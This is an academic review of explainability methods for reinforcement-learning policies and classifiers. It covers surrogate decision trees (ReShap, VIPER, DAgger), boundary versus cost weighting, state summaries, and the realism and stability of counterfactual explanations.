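Qian, Nguyen and colleagues measured each surrogate's fidelity over 100 episodes and also let it play the game. Fidelity was sometimes a poor guide to how well a surrogate played. In MsPacman, the logistic regression for the PPO agent had a fidelity of 82.9 percent but played poorly. In RoadRunner, the decision tree for the DQN agent had a fidelity of only 54.7 percent but outperformed the agent.

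A surrogate with high fidelity can still play badly if its few errors come at the worst moments, such as when a ghost is close. If a surrogate often swaps one action for another that works about as well, it can play well despite low fidelity. RoadRunner's 18 actions include moving, jumping, ducking and firing, and on an empty stretch of road it may hardly matter which the agent picks. The original agent might also play so badly that a surrogate with a different policy beats it.

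The RoadRunner tree is a poor explanation of the DQN agent because it would mispredict the agent's action in almost half of the states, but it may well be a good replacement for the agent. Across both games, decision trees generally played best and linear regressions worst. The tree for PPO scored slightly higher than the PPO agent in MsPacman, but in RoadRunner all three surrogates for PPO scored lower than the agent.

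The 82.9 percent figure also lacks a baseline. The paper doesn't report how often the agent takes its most common action, so it's hard to tell how much of the policy the logistic regression captured.

### Training on every visited state

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits the surrogate to every state the policy visits over 1,000 episodes, paired with the action it takes there, and no longer selects boundary states. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter, so the surrogate would be the same without them. VIPER, a 2018 method, also extracts decision trees from policies without using Shapley values.

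The researchers tested ReShap on the same two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
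| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does so badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. As in the example above, LunarLander numbers the left engine 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3. If similar states call for the left engine half the time and the right engine the other half, the regression predicts 2 and fires the main engine, however much data it is trained on. The extension made this worse by rounding predictions down, so that 6.95 became action 6, whereas ReShap rounds to the nearest number.

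Percentages like −1,471 probably make the surrogate's failures look worse than they are. They depend on the original agent's return, and if that return is small, an ordinary crash becomes a huge negative percentage. The 198.4 percent figure also suggests a small original return, since a surrogate is unlikely to double the return of an agent that already lands well.

The DQN agent in LunarLander is another case where fidelity and return rank the surrogates differently. The tree matched the agent in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of its return, while the logistic regression matched it in 73.0 percent and earned 198.4 percent. Qian, Guo and Zhao treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. This is sensible for someone who wants to replace the network with something simpler, but fidelity matters more for someone who wants to know what the network does, because a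 surrogate that earns nearly twice as much as the agent must be doing something the agent doesn't do.

LunarLander's features, unlike those of the Atari games, have physical meanings. In the PPO agent's tree, one branch fires the main engine if the vertical speed is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. A reader can recognise this as braking a fast descent. But the published trees stop after three levels, while the results in the table come from the complete trees. The published trees may therefore have lower fidelity and return than those in the table.

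### Agents with only one action

The table leaves out A2C in the two Atari games because those agents never changed their action. In MsPacman, the agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and in RoadRunner it took action 4 in all 278,159. The trees therefore had only one leaf, and logistic regression couldn't be fitted to a single class. Qian, Guo and Zhao note that every surrogate matches such an agent trivially, so these results don't help compare the surrogates.

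"Always take action 8" is still a complete and accurate explanation of what that agent did, and a developer who read it would immediately see that something had gone wrong in training. A method that looks only at boundary states presupposes that a boundary exists.

The 2025 extension may have used different A2C agents, since the first ten boundary states in its tables include three different actions for A2C in MsPacman and four in RoadRunner. The single-action agents therefore don't invalidate the extension's A2C results, but they are a reason to count the different actions an agent takes before looking for boundaries between them.

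### CartPole again

ReShap's only direct comparison with SILVER uses CartPole. The researchers trained new agents, collected 200 episodes from each and tested linear rules from both methods over 100 episodes. The two methods performed about equally well.

However, the SILVER rules in this comparison have exactly the same coefficients as those in the January 2025 paper. New agents would almost certainly have produced different coefficients, so the rules seem to come from Li and colleagues' agents. The comparison can still show whether the rules balance a pole, but not which method describes a given policy better.

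We can compare the rules by dividing each one by its weight for rotation speed. For DQN, the weight on the pole's angle is then 1.1 in SILVER's rule and 1.5 in ReShap's. For PPO, it is 1.0 in SILVER's rule and 6.5 in ReShap's. If rules this different can all balance the pole, a high score in CartPole is weak evidence that a rule describes the network it came from.

### The comparison that is missing

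None of the three papers compares boundary states with an equal number of random states labeled by the same policy. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether selecting boundary states helped. The extension's trees may have played well because the boundary states were informative, because the policy supplied the labels, or because the games don't require many different decisions.

Comparing the extension with ReShap doesn't settle the question either. ReShap used hundreds of thousands of training states instead of 36 or 153, didn't select them, and may have used different agents. In MsPacman, the extension's tree for PPO slightly outscored its agent after learning from 36 states, and ReShap's tree matched its agent after learning from the full set. This could mean that a tree needs very few states if they are boundary states, but 36 random states might have worked just as well.

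A suitable experiment would fit the same type of tree to at least three kinds of small dataset, all labelled by one agent's policy, and measure each tree's fidelity and return on new episodes. The first dataset would contain the 36 states that SILVER's geometry selects. The second would contain 36 random visited states, redrawn many times to show how much the results vary by chance. The third would contain 36 states in which the policy's two highest action scores are nearly equal, which is a more direct test of whether a state is near a boundary.

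The comparison would also need a random dataset with a balanced mix of actions. If an agent takes one action in 95 percent of states, 36 random states will include about two with any other action, and 16 percent of such samples will include none. A boundary dataset could perform better just because it contains more of the rare actions, and drawing an equal number of states for each action would also include more of them, without computing Shapley values.

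## Which states should an explanation of a policy be built from?

A policy's action affects the next state, whereas a bank's decision about one applicant doesn't usually affect who applies next. A surrogate that takes over from a policy can therefore end up in states the policy never visits. This is one way two surrogates with similar fidelity can perform very differently, as the two pole-balancing trees from the 2017 study by Bastani, Kim and Bastani did.

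Suppose a surrogate matches the original in 99.9 percent of the states the original visits, and a task takes 100 steps. If errors had no effect on later states, we would expect 0.1 errors per run. But if the first error leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later choice is also wrong, we would expect about 5. With 200 steps, we would expect about 19, because a longer task leaves more chances for a first error and more time for others to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in general, an error rate of ε can lead to as many as T²ε errors over T steps.

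### DAgger: labelling the states that the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects training data from the surrogate's own runs.

1. Run the original policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a surrogate to this record.
3. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the original for its action in each of these states, and add the results to the data.
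5. Fit a new surrogate to all the data and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In one test, the original was a person steering a kart in a racing game, and the surrogate was a linear rule that steered from the screen image. Training the surrogate on more of the person's laps didn't help, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the original was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A surrogate trained only on the program's play often got stuck against an obstacle, a situation missing from its training data. Surrogates trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck.

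Whether an explanation needs these extra states depends on its purpose. Fitting a surrogate to every state the original policy visits, as ReShap does, is enough to describe the policy's ordinary behavior. If we want to know what the policy would do after a disturbance, or if the surrogate will take control, we also need labels for states the policy doesn't usually visit.

With DAgger, a single error can still lose a lot of reward. Ross and colleagues show that a surrogate with an error rate of ε in the states it reaches itself loses at most u × T × ε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original takes over afterwards. In the kart game u should be small, since the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. In pole balancing, one wrong push at a bad moment can lose all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better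 than before.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore concentrate the surrogate's accuracy on the states where mistakes cost most. Their method, VIPER, works like DAgger but resamples the collected states before fitting each decision tree. It draws a state s with a probability proportional to

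V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the original policy. V(s) is the value of the action that the original policy chooses. The weight is therefore the expected reward that the worst action in that state would lose.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting errors isn't enough to judge a surrogate. With 300 time steps, a side exit near the left end is worth 300 points and the right end is worth 299.5. The best policy goes left and takes the side exit. A surrogate that always goes left makes one error in 300 steps, at the exit, and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns 299.5 points.

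In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The researchers think VIPER's trees are smaller because VIPER gives priority to states where mistakes are serious. But even 769 nodes are too many for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to VIPER on these grounds, arguing that a computer can always list the rules behind a decision, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

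As with SILVER's rules for CartPole, a good score doesn't guarantee a good description of the policy. On a version of pole balancing, a VIPER tree with a single split earned the maximum reward. On simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in its test games. An automated check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball, although the original network didn't fail from that position.

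### Two states with opposite weights

VIPER and methods that look for boundary points favour different states. Suppose a policy has two actions, worth 10.0 and 9.9 in state A and 10 and 2 in state B. The action gap, the difference between the best and second-best values, is 0.1 in A and 8 in B. VIPER gives B 80 times the weight of A. A method that favours boundaries might instead use the weight

1 / (gap + η),

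where η is a small constant that keeps the weight finite. With η at 0.1, A's weight is 5 and B's is about 0.12, so A counts about 40 times as much as B.

The conflict is even clearer when a policy outputs only probabilities. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each probability as the action's value. If a state is exactly on the boundary between two actions, with a probability of 50 percent for each, the two values are equal, so VIPER gives the state zero weight and ignores it.

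Cost weighting is right when the surrogate will replace the policy, because the total loss is the sum of the losses from the surrogate's wrong choices in the states it visits. One error in B does as much damage as 80 in A. Frequency matters too, since a surrogate that meets states like A hundreds of times per run and gets most of them wrong can lose more there than in B. Cost weighting also suits a reader who wants to know how the policy handles dangerous situations.

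Boundary weighting is right when the question is where the policy switches. Suppose a driving policy brakes at speeds above 100, and the harm from a wrong choice grows slowly on either side of that speed. A surrogate that brakes above 103 would drive almost as well, so weighting states by that harm would do little to correct it, even though the surrogate gives the wrong speed at which the policy starts to brake.

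However, boundary weighting can waste effort on choices that hardly matter. Where RoadRunner's actions are nearly interchangeable, tiny errors in the network's estimates determine which one it ranks highest. There could be many boundaries in these states, with no useful pattern. A surrogate would have to be more complicated to reproduce them, and its reader would learn little about how the agent plays.

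### When a mistake at the boundary is expensive

States near a boundary aren't always as harmless as state A, for at least three reasons.

The agent's value estimates may be wrong. If a network estimates 10.0 and 9.9 for two actions that are really worth 10 and 2, its policy is close to switching to a very bad action. VIPER relies on the same estimates, so it would give this state almost no weight, but a developer looking for faults would want to see it.

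A small change in the state can also make a large difference to the outcome. Suppose a robot runs towards a ditch. Jumping is worth 10 if its speed is at least 5 and 2 if it is slower, while stopping is always worth 6. The best action changes at a speed of 5, but the action gap is 4 on both sides, so choosing the wrong action at 4.99 or 5.01 loses 4. A search for states close to the boundary would find these two, but a search for small action gaps would miss them.

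Finally, two good actions may be nearly tied while a third is terrible. If a car can steer left or right around a fallen tree, the values might be 10 for left, 9.9 for right and 2 for straight ahead. The action gap is only 0.1, but VIPER's weight is 8 because it compares the best action with the worst. This state is important under both weightings. The surrogate can go left or right with little difference in value, but it must not go straight as a compromise between them.

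### A test of boundary weighting

*Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) tests boundary weighting on two kinds of task. In one, a business decides how much stock to order, with 825 states and five order sizes. In the other, a system decides whether to admit new arrivals to a queue, with 651 states and two actions. Both are small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Pokou trained neural networks to reproduce that policy's actions, with and without the weight 1/(gap + η). The table shows averages over several versions of each task and 15 runs.

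| Task | Training | States with the wrong action | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | unweighted | 1.17% | 0.008 |
| Stock | boundary-weighted | 0.83% | 0.010 |
| Queue | unweighted | 0.38% | 0.004 |
| Queue | boundary-weighted | 0.03% | 0.001 |

Boundary weighting reduced the number of errors in both tasks, but the value lost in the stock task rose slightly. Although this rise is within the variation between runs, it fits the argument above that boundary weighting gives less weight to states where errors lose a lot of value.

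The networks learned from up to 6,400 labels, roughly eight to ten per state. These labels probably covered nearly every state, so the results measure how well the networks fit a policy that was already known almost everywhere. An explanation usually has to infer the rest of the policy from far fewer labels. Pokou also reports that three standard reinforcement-learning methods chose the wrong action in 12 to 62 percent of states. This comparison is hardly fair, since those methods had to find good actions from rewards while the networks were given the correct actions as labels.

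The paper also proves that with two actions, the value lost by a wrong choice is exactly the action gap. Suppose a surrogate errs only in states where the gap is below some limit, and the time it spends in such states is proportional to that limit. Halving the limit then cuts the maximum loss to a quarter. Pokou uses this to explain why surrogates that err only near boundaries lose little value. But the result equally supports VIPER, because a surrogate can make errors that lose little value and still perform well. The study has no network weighted by lost value, so it doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

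### How much of a policy do its boundaries contain?

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) argues that we can reconstruct an entire policy from its boundaries because, as with classifiers, labels deep inside a region add little once we know its edges. Pokou concludes that queries should concentrate on states where the action gap is close to zero.

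An explanation needs one labelled state from each region as well as the boundaries, because a threshold of 0.62 doesn't show whether the policy acts above or below it. The paper states that boundaries determine the policy, but a later proof adds the missing labels. The correction is small when there are few regions.

The claim about the number of queries is harder to accept. The paper argues that this number depends on the complexity of the boundaries, which it measures by counting the pairs of actions whose regions touch. For our bank, the count is 1, and it would still be 1 with ten features instead of two, although a flat boundary takes more queries to locate in ten dimensions. The paper gives no explicit formula for the number of queries and describes its result as mainly conceptual.

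The theory covers policies with a simple structure, such as ordering less as stock rises, and assumes that each action's region is convex. Convex regions always meet at flat boundaries, so this excludes the curved boundaries that cause most of the difficulty in many dimensions. Pokou acknowledges that the advantage can disappear when regions are fragmented or irregular, as they may well be in a policy learned by a neural network.

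### STACHE: mapping the region around one state

When a policy's states are discrete, we can sometimes map its boundaries around a state without fitting a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from one state and queries the policy on every state one step away, where a step moves one number by 1 or changes one category. It continues outward from states with the same action and stops at those with a different one. This finds the connected region of states that share the action and the smallest changes that lead to a different action. The map has perfect fidelity because every label comes from the policy itself.

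One test of STACHE used a game in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. When a fully trained agent was at the passenger's location, it chose "pick up", and the region for that action contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When the agent was driving towards a passenger, the region for "go south" contained 125 of the game's 500 states. An agent halfway through training wrongly went north from the same place, and its region contained only that state.

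A small region can therefore mean that the policy is precise or that it is confused. To tell which, we need to know whether the action is right and how bad a mistake would be. The taxi game's standard rules also penalize mistakes heavily, deducting ten points for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. A surrogate that extended "pick up" by one cell would lose those points just past the boundary.

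The full search becomes slow when regions are large, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops once it has found all the smallest changes. The map also includes states that the agent could never reach in play, so it shows how the policy responds to its inputs but not how often those responses matter.

### Showing people the states that matter

Some methods explain a policy by showing people what the agent does in a few selected states, rather than by fitting a surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, treats such summaries as a separate way of explaining a policy. The best-known ones choose states by how harmful a mistake would be, as VIPER does, which tends to exclude states where the agent is nearly indifferent between actions.

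Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one where the best action is worth much more than the average of all the actions. They trained two driving policies, the worse of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. They showed both policies to 60 participants in three groups, which saw either ten critical states, randomly selected states or a one-minute recording for each policy, and then asked how likely participants would be to take control in various situations. The group that saw critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also rated the better policy higher on trust, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

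In an earlier study with 72 people, the team invented sets of critical states for Pong and put different faults in them. People trusted the policy much less when it took a wrong action in a critical state. Leaving out an important critical state had no significant effect on trust, even though the team meant the omission to show that the policy didn't recognise the danger. People evidently find it harder to notice a state missing from a summary than a wrong action in it.

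*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects short video clips around important states. It measures importance as the difference between the best and worst action values, which is essentially VIPER's weight. In the experiments, people watched clips of pairs of Pac-Man agents and chose the agent they would want to play for them. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with a version that avoids showing similar states. That version's advantage over basic HIGHLIGHTS was clearest when the two agents were close in ability.

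These results support choosing states by cost when people have to decide which agent to trust. Neither team compared the states it chose with states close to a decision boundary, or asked people to work out where the agent's decisions change.

The selection also depends on the agent's own values, so with a poorly trained agent it may miss the states that people would consider important. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgments of several agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises the separate problem that two agents may act alike in the states both consider important, even if one is much better overall. Their summaries would then look similar, because HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the states where the agents differ.

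## Are the nearest boundary points realistic, and do they last?

A summary such as HIGHLIGHTS shows people only states that the agent met in play, but a search for boundary points may return inputs that are unlikely or impossible. For example, the boundary point nearest to Ana, the applicant who earns 18,000 and owes 12,000, has a debt of −2,400. A negative debt is easy to notice and rule out when there are only two features, but with hundreds of features, impossible or unlikely combinations are both more common and harder to recognise.

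### Why the nearest point is often an unlikely input

Suppose a model reads images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its score is a weighted sum in which all the weights have the same size but some are negative. Switching 16 pixels between black and white, each in the direction that raises the score, could add or remove a visible piece of a stroke. Changing all 784 pixels by just 0.02 in the directions that raise the score has about the same effect on it. The second change is about a seventh as large in straight-line distance (0.56 against 4), so a search for the nearest boundary point will select it over the first. The result looks like the original digit under a faint pattern that ordinary handwriting wouldn't produce.

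Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a more general reason. Training examples fill a tiny part of a high-dimensional input space, and examples of different classes lie far apart in it. A nearby input with a different label is therefore unlikely to resemble the training data, and the model is less reliable on such inputs. The problem is smaller for tabular data because its features are related in simpler ways, and changing only a few features at a time tends to preserve those relationships.

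Training does little to shape a model's regions far from the data. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures made of random pixels in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). One type of network labelled all of them "bird", and another labelled them "frog" or "automobile". A boundary point this far from the data may reflect the type of network more than what it learned from its training data.

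### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The search for one is almost the same calculation as the search for a counterfactual. DeepFool, a well-known attack, moves an input x by

−f(x) / |w|² × w,

where f is the model's score, which is zero at the boundary, and w is the list of weights. (For a curved model, it repeats this step with the local slopes as weights.) The bank's score is income − 2 × debt − 30,000, so w is (1, −2) and |w|² is 5. Ben, who earns 39,800 and owes 5,000, has a score of −200. The attack therefore adds 40 to his income and takes 80 off his debt, which is exactly his closest counterfactual by straight-line distance.

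Wachter and colleagues' method instead minimises (f(x′) − s)² + λ × d(x, x′), where s is a target score and λ sets how much distance counts. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two methods can give the same point for a linear score. They do so as λ shrinks to zero. The paper gives a larger value of λ, but by its own formula that value would leave Ben 40 short of the threshold.

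The team then ran the methods on data about incomes and bail decisions, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. For a counterfactual method and an attack of the same type, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. It fell as low as 0.63 when one method followed the model's gradient and the other searched only among inputs that a generative model could produce. But an attack and a counterfactual method that both searched only among such inputs also agreed closely, so restricting the search to realistic inputs doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks.

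Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what their features mean to people. A change in salary is easy to put into words, unlike a change to 784 pixels. Freiesleben argues that they also differ formally, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified and only counterfactuals must be as close as possible to the original input. A classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as the image of a 9 that most resembles a given 3.

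This second view seems more useful for explanation because it separates what the model does from whether the model is right. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant but would accept her if she reported two more pets than she has. A developer who treats this as a counterfactual learns that the model responds to the number of pets. To call it an adversarial example, the developer would also need to know that the bank should still refuse her, which can't be learned from the model. A meaningless input may have no correct answer.

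### Which point counts as nearest

Ana is 36,000 short of the bank's threshold, and her debt can't fall below zero. Suppose we measure distance as a weight c times the size of the change in her income, plus the size of the change in her debt. Closing the gap by one unit then adds c to the distance if her income changes, or 0.5 if her debt changes.

With c at 0.51, she would reach the nearest boundary point by clearing all her debt and earning 12,000 more, for an income of 30,000. With c at 0.49, she would reach it by earning 36,000 more, for an income of 54,000, and would still owe 12,000. At exactly 0.5, these two points and every point on the line segment between them are equally near. The bank's rule is the same in all three cases. The choice of c is a judgement about how hard it is to earn money compared with repaying it, and nobody can determine that from the model.

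The usual distance measures can also be misleading for images. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that moving an object slightly or changing the lighting alters many pixel values, although people see no relevant difference. A photograph shifted by one pixel may therefore count as farther from the original than a noisy copy that the model places in another class.

### Counterfactuals with no training example behind them

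Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, test for one type of suspicious boundary point. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a training example that the model correctly places in the same class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a connected region with no such example. For instance, the classifier that accepts numbers from 0.62 upwards might also accept those between 0.10 and 0.12, although no accepted training example lies there. The nearest counterfactual for 0.2 would then be 0.12, which is unjustified.

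Their procedure looks for such pockets around an input.

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Query the model on many random points in the ball, and keep those that get the other class.
3. Link any two of these points that are closer than a small distance ε. Points that connect to the training example through a chain of links are justified.
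4. If some groups remain unconnected, extend the search outwards to the next training example, and repeat until every group has either connected to an example or stopped growing.

The team applied this to random forests and, for one dataset, also to a support vector machine.

| Dataset and model | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of flipped points that are unjustified |
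|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Crescents, forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Re-offending, forest | 81% | 26.6% |

Reading only the first column would overstate the danger. In the iris data, 41 percent of inputs have an unjustified counterfactual nearby, but only about one in 2,000 flipped points is unjustified. A second test therefore measured how often three search methods return justified counterfactuals, using only inputs for which more than a quarter of the flipped points were unjustified. Between 63 and 100 percent of the counterfactuals they returned were justified, depending on the dataset and method. For Growing Spheres, the team's own earlier algorithm, the figure was 63 percent on the iris data and 94 percent on the re-offending data. The other two methods did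 as well or better. Neither simply minimises straight-line distance, and the team suggests that a method can avoid pockets by accepting a greater distance.

A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), names overfitting and excessive generalisation as possible causes of misleading counterfactuals. But a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still have no unjustified counterfactuals. This is true of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, because the straight line from any input to that example stays within the same predicted class. Logistic regression has none either, because its single flat boundary can't create isolated regions.

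Being justified is much weaker than being realistic. Ana's boundary point is justified because a path connects it to the bank's accepted customers without crossing the boundary, even though its debt of −2,400 is unrealistic. A pocket can also be correct if the model generalizes correctly to a kind of applicant missing from the training data.

### When an unrealistic point is good enough

One reply is that the model really does change its decision at a boundary point, even an unrealistic one. That is enough for testing robustness. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits automatically and pays the sender five euros for each misdirected letter. If a few dots around a 0 make the model read it as a 5, someone can draw them on purpose, so it hardly matters how rarely they occur by accident. The dots still have to cause the misreading after printing and from the camera's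 angle.

The same reply applies to a check for discrimination. A record in which only the applicant's race has changed may not describe any real person, but if the decision changes too, the model is using race. Odd boundary points may even be a good guide to what a model has learned. According to one theory of adversarial examples, models rely on patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class.

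The reply fails when someone has to act on the explanation. Ana can't have negative debt, and Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation unconnected to any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous to a physician. The reply also fails for a surrogate meant to describe ordinary applicants, because the rule may differ where the boundary point lies.

Even a realistic point can fail as advice, because people need time to change their circumstances. Freiesleben describes an applicant who works for years to reach the salary she needs, but the bank refuses her again because she is now five years older or because it has replaced its model.

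### What retraining does to a boundary point

Suppose the bank retrains its model on new data and the threshold moves from 30,000 to 30,500. Only applicants with scores in between get a different decision. If they make up 1 percent of all applicants, the model's accuracy can change by at most 1 percentage point. But Ben, who followed the advice to earn 200 more, now has a score of exactly 30,000, and the bank refuses him again. Every other counterfactual on the old boundary fails too, though they would all still work if the threshold had fallen.

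Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often counterfactuals fail in this way. For each of six datasets, they trained a network, found counterfactuals for it, and then trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights and another 100 each trained without one of the examples. On average, 58 percent of the counterfactuals chosen for their short straight-line distance failed with new starting weights, and 44 percent failed when one example was missing.

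We would expect about half of the counterfactuals to fail if the boundary is equally likely to move either way. But with another search method, 94 percent failed on a seizure dataset, which suggests that those counterfactuals lay in small regions that hardly any of the other networks shared.

A retrained model can still make mostly the same decisions, even when failure rates are high. Somepalli and colleagues took flat slices through the input space, each containing three training photographs, and compared pairs of networks at 2,500 points per slice. Two copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from different starting weights, chose the same class at 84 percent of the points. Two vision transformers, a different type of network, agreed at 75 percent. Wider networks tended to agree more, and networks of very different types agreed less. Agreement broke down when a fifth of the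 training labels were wrong and the network was only just large enough to fit them, because the regions assigned to each class split into many small fragments that differed from one training run to the next.

These results are compatible with those of Black and colleagues. Most points on a slice are far enough from any boundary to keep their class when the boundary shifts slightly, but the nearest counterfactuals all lie so close to a boundary that a slight shift can change their class.

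### Retraining only the last layer

Many classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final layer called the head turns the embedding into a class. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder fixed and retrained a linear head several times, changing only its random starting weights. They then searched from each embedding for a point that the head assigned to a different class, within a fixed radius and number of steps.

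With the language model BERT as the encoder for film reviews, every head had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, but the share of successful searches varied by 33 points. Across the 23 combinations of dataset and encoder tested, the gap between the heads with the most and the fewest successes ranged from 6 to 59 points, with a median of 22. Accuracy varied by at most 3 points in all but one combination, a chest X-ray classifier, where it varied by 14.

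These gaps may overstate how far the boundary moved. As the paper describes the search, each step's length is proportional to the size of the head's weights. Doubling all the weights doesn't move the boundary but makes the steps twice as long, so the search can reach more flips before it runs out of steps. The heads probably also differ because training stopped early. The loss for a linear head has no local minima worse than the global one, so training to completion should leave little effect from the starting weights.

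The study measures how often a search finds any change of class, whereas the question about Ben was whether a particular counterfactual survives retraining. Because the search changes embeddings, a successful result may not correspond to any real text or image, as Gemou and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that some successful searches ended far from any example of the new class.

### Models built to look harmless

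A developer can also exploit these weaknesses on purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows this for several common search methods, and *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) extends the warning to methods that score the importance of each feature. A developer can build a model whose explanations look benign while its decisions are not. It is less clear how well this works if the developer doesn't know which method an auditor will use. Auditors therefore have reason to try several methods and to query the model directly on cases that worry them.

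### Three remedies and their price

The first remedy is to search only among plausible inputs. Vlassopoulos and colleagues do this by bisecting towards real training examples, so they need the training data. For images they also need an autoencoder, which can introduce errors. If the classifier labels the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original image differently from the image itself, they consider it hopeless to explain the boundary this way.

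Plausible points also tend to be farther away. Black and colleagues tested a method that searches an autoencoder's codes. On home equity credit data, 15 percent of its counterfactuals failed when the model was retrained from new starting weights, compared with 61 percent of those chosen for a short straight-line distance. But the autoencoder method's counterfactuals were on average 12 times as far from the original input.

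*Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training the model so that its counterfactuals are plausible and involve only changes people can make, instead of changing how the counterfactuals are searched for. This could help a developer who is still building a model, but not an outsider who wants to explain an existing one.

The second remedy is to require a margin. If Ben earns 1,000 more instead of 200, his score is 30,800, and he gets the loan even if the threshold rises to 30,500. Going farther from the original input always adds to the margin when the boundary is flat, but it may not when the boundary is curved. For example, if a classifier accepts only numbers from 0.62 to 0.90 and the original input is 0.3, then 0.89 is farther from the input than 0.70 is, but much closer to a boundary. Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual's distance from the original input explained at most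 17 percent of the variation in how often it failed.

Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. It does this by maximising the model's average confidence at ten points along the line from an all-zero input to the candidate. The table shows how far the counterfactuals were from the original inputs and how many failed when the model was retrained from new starting weights. Distances are comparable only within a row.

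| Dataset | Failed, ordinary | Failed, stable | Distance, ordinary | Distance, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Seizures | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Home equity credit | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |

The extra distance ranges from 17 percent for seizures to about 15 times the original distance for home equity credit. An applicant might accept a larger change in exchange for advice that lasts, but the new point no longer shows where the boundary is. If the bank tells Ben only about the 1,000, he will conclude that he needs five times as much as he does.

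A point that isn't the closest can also include changes that don't affect the decision. In Freiesleben's example, a woman is shown an alternative application that differs from the closest one only in listing her as a man. She might think her sex affected the decision when it didn't.

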